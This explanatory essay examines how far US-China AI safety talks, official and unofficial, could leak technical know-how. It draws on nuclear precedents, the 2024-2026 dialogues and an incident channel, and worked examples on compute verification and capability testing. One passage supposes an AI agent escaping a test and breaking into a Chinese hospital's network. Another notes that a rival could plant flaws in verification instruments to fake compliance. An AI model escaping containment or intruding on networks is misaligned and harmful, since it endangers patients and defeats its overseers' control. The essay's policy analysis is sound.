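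The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Americans could describe a coded switch in the arming circuit and leave out the codes and the warhead. Soviet engineers could then design their own version without months of instruction.

Later locks were built much more deeply into the weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share the technology with China in the early 1990s because officials feared it would reveal too much about American weapons. American officials had the same fear after 2001, when they considered offering the locks to Pakistan. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch that could turn off their weapons.

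The United States could thus safely discuss the locks with a rival at one level of detail but not at another. A list of approved topics would not have captured that difference, because both discussions would have fallen under "permissive action links."

### The Chinese and American weapons laboratories

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to set up contacts between American and Chinese nuclear scientists, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories involved. The main Chinese partner was the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons.

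The Americans offered their knowledge of arms control monitoring and of accounting for fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. Accounting means weighing the material, sealing its containers and checking that nobody removes any. The laboratories demonstrated such a system in Beijing in 1998. It could help China prevent theft without helping it design better warheads.

The United States also gained intelligence from contact with Chinese weapons scientists. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recounts that American visitors saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. Their hosts showed them some test tunnels, and what the visitors learned about the rock and the tunnels' depth later let the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

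In 1999 the House committee under Christopher Cox alleged that the contacts between the laboratories had let American nuclear secrets reach China. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the programme, states that "elaborate controls" governed the meetings from the beginning. The officials and scientists who set up the exchanges had foreseen the risk, but the existence of controls does not prove that no one disclosed secrets.

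In their own damage assessment in April 1999, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage. They also listed conferences, publications, contact with foreign scientists and China's own research among the sources of its progress, and said they could not determine how much each had contributed. Outsiders, who lack the agencies' access to secret evidence, have little hope of determining it.

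The government cancelled the exchanges anyway after the committee's allegations, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Fifteen years later, the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing for their return, beginning with "less sensitive activities". Meanwhile, the two countries cooperated on civilian nuclear security and opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016.

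This was an official programme, and it ended because Congress did not believe that officials had contained it. An official exchange therefore has to convince people who did not take part, which is difficult when the records are secret.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and the two governments held them in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The Americans had said beforehand that their technology controls were not open to negotiation. At the meeting they raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

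A training method was unlikely to leak at such a meeting. Diplomats do not usually know training methods, and the most technical subject in the public summaries is each side's general approach to risk.

The governments planned more rounds, but two years later ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* still described Geneva as their last dialogue on AI safety. The leaders did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise didn't require either country to explain how its AI systems or its nuclear command worked, and it gave neither a way to check the other.

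### The incident channel

Talks resumed in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for about eight hours in New York in September and discussed how the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

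The U.S. and Chinese announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government called it AI. Neither announcement defines an incident. The Tribune's commentary points out that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, which is not yet true of AI incidents.

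Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described the kinds of incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report incidents, so that officials would know about them.

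If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would need to know which addresses the agent was using, which machines it had reached and how to recognise it. This information would not help a Chinese company train a model. But the hospital would also want to know which software flaw the agent exploited, and a description of an unrepaired flaw could be used to attack American hospitals too. Even a warning without any details would reveal that the company has a system able to break in.

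The sender could wait until engineers had repaired the flaw, but by then the warning might be useless. Triolo thought whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. They could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a short form that covers the victim, the time and the signs of intrusion. They could decide later whether to share anything about the method.

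Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech in November. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relays The Hindu, reports much the same. Talks about testing could reveal much more than accident reports, depending on what the negotiators count as a best practice.

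### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on the risks of AI and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

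BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. This claim needs better confirmation. The article does not say what the guardrails are, and in the Chinese account Xi urged more coordination, which is weaker than an agreement on guardrails. The White House had not published its own account when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate AI exchange that both governments had promised for November.

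Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department announced limits on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. The Trump administration evidently saw no contradiction in discussing accidents with China while trying to slow its progress. Chinese officials objected to the limits but did not cancel the meeting.

### Scientists and former officials

Private citizens and groups also hold unofficial talks on policy, known as track II diplomacy. The advisory group Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk. Some bring together former officials and policy experts. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes one series on AI and national security, in which both sides kept their work discreet, partly to help their governments gain confidence in talking directly.

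The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The early meetings took place in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants talk in private and then publish a statement that lists its signatories. In Beijing in March 2024, for example, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

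Unofficial meetings often use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A Chinese professor can therefore disagree with his government's position without being publicly named. The rule does not protect technical secrets, because participants may use any information they hear. An organiser who wants to prevent leaks has to control the agenda and the guest list.

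Published statements give the conclusions of such a meeting but leave out the conversation over dinner. In this respect the dialogues are informal channels, although some have invitations, agendas and agreed minutes, which make them more formal than the contacts between engineers in Collins's laser study.

### Are the private talks the leaky ones?

According to a familiar view, governments can contain official exchanges, but private contacts leak information. Supporters of the nuclear laboratory programme defended the first claim when they described the programme's controls. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, come closest to defending the second. They warn that unofficial AI talks could spread information about how to build more dangerous systems, or unintentionally disclose what a country's systems can already do. They still consider the talks promising, and propose limiting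 these risks by choosing suitable topics, such as the lessons that countries have learned from regulating AI.

One well-documented private conversation supports the familiar view. In January 1985 Peter Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, met Chinese scientists in a Beijing hotel room and answered their questions about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. He pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing on national defence information. No American official was there to stop him, though one might have been at a meeting of the later laboratory programme. However, Lee knew he should not discuss the subject, so this was not a careless remark. The government later declassified much of the subject, and people still disagree about how much harm he did.

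Lee had secrets to reveal because he worked on classified research. Many of the professors at AI safety dialogues publish their work and have never seen a leading company's training code. An engineer from such a company could reveal much more, whether the meeting was official or private. The risk of a leak therefore probably depends more on who attends than on whether a government convened the meeting.

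A two-day meeting is too short to teach anyone to manage a large training run, so the main risk of including company researchers is that they might reveal insights that can be stated in a sentence.

An essay on the website China-US Focus argues that official AI talks tend to stall on sanctions and restrictions, because political tension has become unavoidable whenever the two governments meet. The exchange of complaints in Geneva fits this description well. The essay recommends making more use of unofficial (track II) meetings.

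The best historical support for unofficial talks comes from nuclear testing. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration did not want a test ban, so an official project like this was unlikely. The private project showed that Soviet authorities would accept American monitoring equipment on their territory. Two years later the governments ran their own joint experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The private project may have made this easier, though Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations was surely more important.

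There is less evidence that private AI talks have had such an effect. Brookings presents its dialogue as preparation for the official one, but the participants have an obvious reason to think so, and Biden and Xi had other reasons to meet. Founders Pledge recommends donations to unofficial diplomacy, but its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* calls public discussion of the value of this work "often extremely fuzzy", with much talk of trust and little explanation of how trust changes policy.

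Official and private talks can also help each other. Scientists can work out privately whether an inspection method is technically possible, but only governments can promise to admit the inspectors. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Participants in private talks, such as retired generals and professors, cannot answer an incident hotline on their government's behalf.

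### Sorting topics by what they reveal

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working on AI safety with a rival. The work could advance the most capable AI systems generally, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. The first risk arises because some safety methods also make models more useful, as RLHF did. The table shows how these risks apply to the four areas of research they considered.

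| Area | Advancing AI generally | Helping the rival catch up | Exposing other secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or computers | Unlikely for simple checks | Low if inspectors only confirm what both sides already know | Inspectors could see hardware and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols: written standards and good practice | Very low | Minimal where knowledge is already shared | Low if the text avoids sensitive detail | No direct access, but a country could bend standards in its favour |
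| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Possible, since general tools have many uses | Possible, though partners may notice misuse | High if the project builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or hidden flaws in software |
| Evaluations: measuring what models can do | Mostly indirect | Serious for methods that bring out a model's best performance | High for cyberattacks, low for biased answers | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

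The study classes verification and protocols as easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. These are reasoned opinions, and nobody has measured how much past cooperation in each area gave away. Siddiqui and a co-author also work for the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the International Dialogues, so they have an interest in finding topics that are safe to discuss. But the study does not dismiss the risks, and its classification is useful to readers who would weigh them differently.

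One possible protocol is a common standard for protecting model weights, the closest AI equivalent of the permissive action link. Americans would be safer if terrorists could not steal a dangerous Chinese model, and Chinese people would be safer if terrorists could not steal an American one. The two countries could agree on what a secure system must achieve while keeping their own designs secret, as countries have done with international encryption standards. If they compared their defences, each would learn where to attack the other. The standard would not protect the many Chinese models whose developers publish the weights.

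Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, chose topics differently, by comparing more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find common ground and setting aside subjects that seemed too sensitive. This is a good way to find topics that both governments would accept, but it can't show how much detail is safe to share, which was the difficulty with the nuclear locks.

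### Checking how much computing a country used

Suppose the two countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and China wants to check one American training run. The company says that it used 10,000 chips for 30 days, and the chip's published specifications give a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips could have performed at most

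10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million = 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is about a quarter of the limit.

The inspector needs to confirm the number of chips, their type and the length of the run. He does not need to see the training data, the code or the finished weights, or to know how efficiently the company used its chips. Training runs achieve well below their chips' top speed, and the exact figure is a valuable secret because it reflects the skill of the company's engineers.

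With 50,000 chips, however, the maximum would be 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit. At 40% of top speed, the company would have used only about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations and kept its promise, but it could prove this only by revealing its efficiency or letting a device count the operations. The check therefore starts to expose know-how as the run gets closer to the limit. Negotiators could avoid some of this by limiting chips and days instead of operations.

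An inspector also sees things he did not come to see, such as the door locks and the type of network equipment. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries including Russia and the United States flew over one another's territory, dealt with a similar problem by certifying the cameras and limiting their resolution in advance. A data centre could admit only an agreed instrument. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival who helps design the instrument could hide a flaw that makes it give false readings, and suggest developing it in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

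Instruments in declared data centres cannot detect undeclared ones, so countries would need other ways to look for hidden chips, such as sales records or satellite images. These could be more intrusive than inspecting the declared sites. Methods for verifying computing are also at an early stage, which is a reason for the two countries to research them together, since neither will trust a device that only the other understands.

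### Testing for dangerous abilities

Evaluations can pose a technology transfer risk even though they measure a model without improving it, because testers may find better ways to use the model. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find unknown flaws in software, so they give it 100 programs that each contain one flaw. With plain instructions, the model finds 20. The testers then devise a method with extra tools and a particular order of steps, and the model finds 60.

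They could tell a rival four things:

- that they test for this ability before releasing a model;
- that the model found 60 flaws;
- which 100 programs they used;
- how they raised the score from 20 to 60.

The first is nearly harmless and could encourage the rival to run its own tests. The score reveals what the American model can do, which might alarm the rival or prompt it to speed up. The programs would give the rival's developers a training target, and if the flaws were real and unrepaired, the list would also directly help an attacker.

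The method could be the most valuable of all, because the rival might use it to triple its own model's score without new training. Bucknall and colleagues give a real example. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. This testing technique was also an algorithmic insight, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models.

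Some evaluations don't carry this risk. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers reveals little of military value, and the two countries could share the work of testing in Chinese and English. For dangerous abilities, they could discuss when companies should test, whether outsiders should take part and who can stop a release. Bessent's "best practices" could mean only these procedures. If they also included testing methods, the talks would be among the riskier kinds in the table.

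China would gain more access from joint testing than the United States would, unless Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. The American government already tests Chinese models whose weights are public, without asking permission. Chinese testers can use the leading American models only through the companies' interfaces, where heavy use might be mistaken for distillation.

### Has anything leaked?

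Bucknall and colleagues explain how AI safety cooperation could pass on capability, but they cite no case in which official or unofficial AI talks did so. This is only mildly reassuring, because their study considers possible future risks and did not investigate past meetings. A participant who heard a useful training idea in Venice could have used it at home without telling anyone, and the company it came from might have assumed that its rival found it independently.

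Any leak through talks would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary scientific contact. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. Most of these papers have no foreign co-author, but those that do usually involve months of shared work, while a dialogue lasts a few days. A government worried about leaking know-how would learn more by looking at these projects first.
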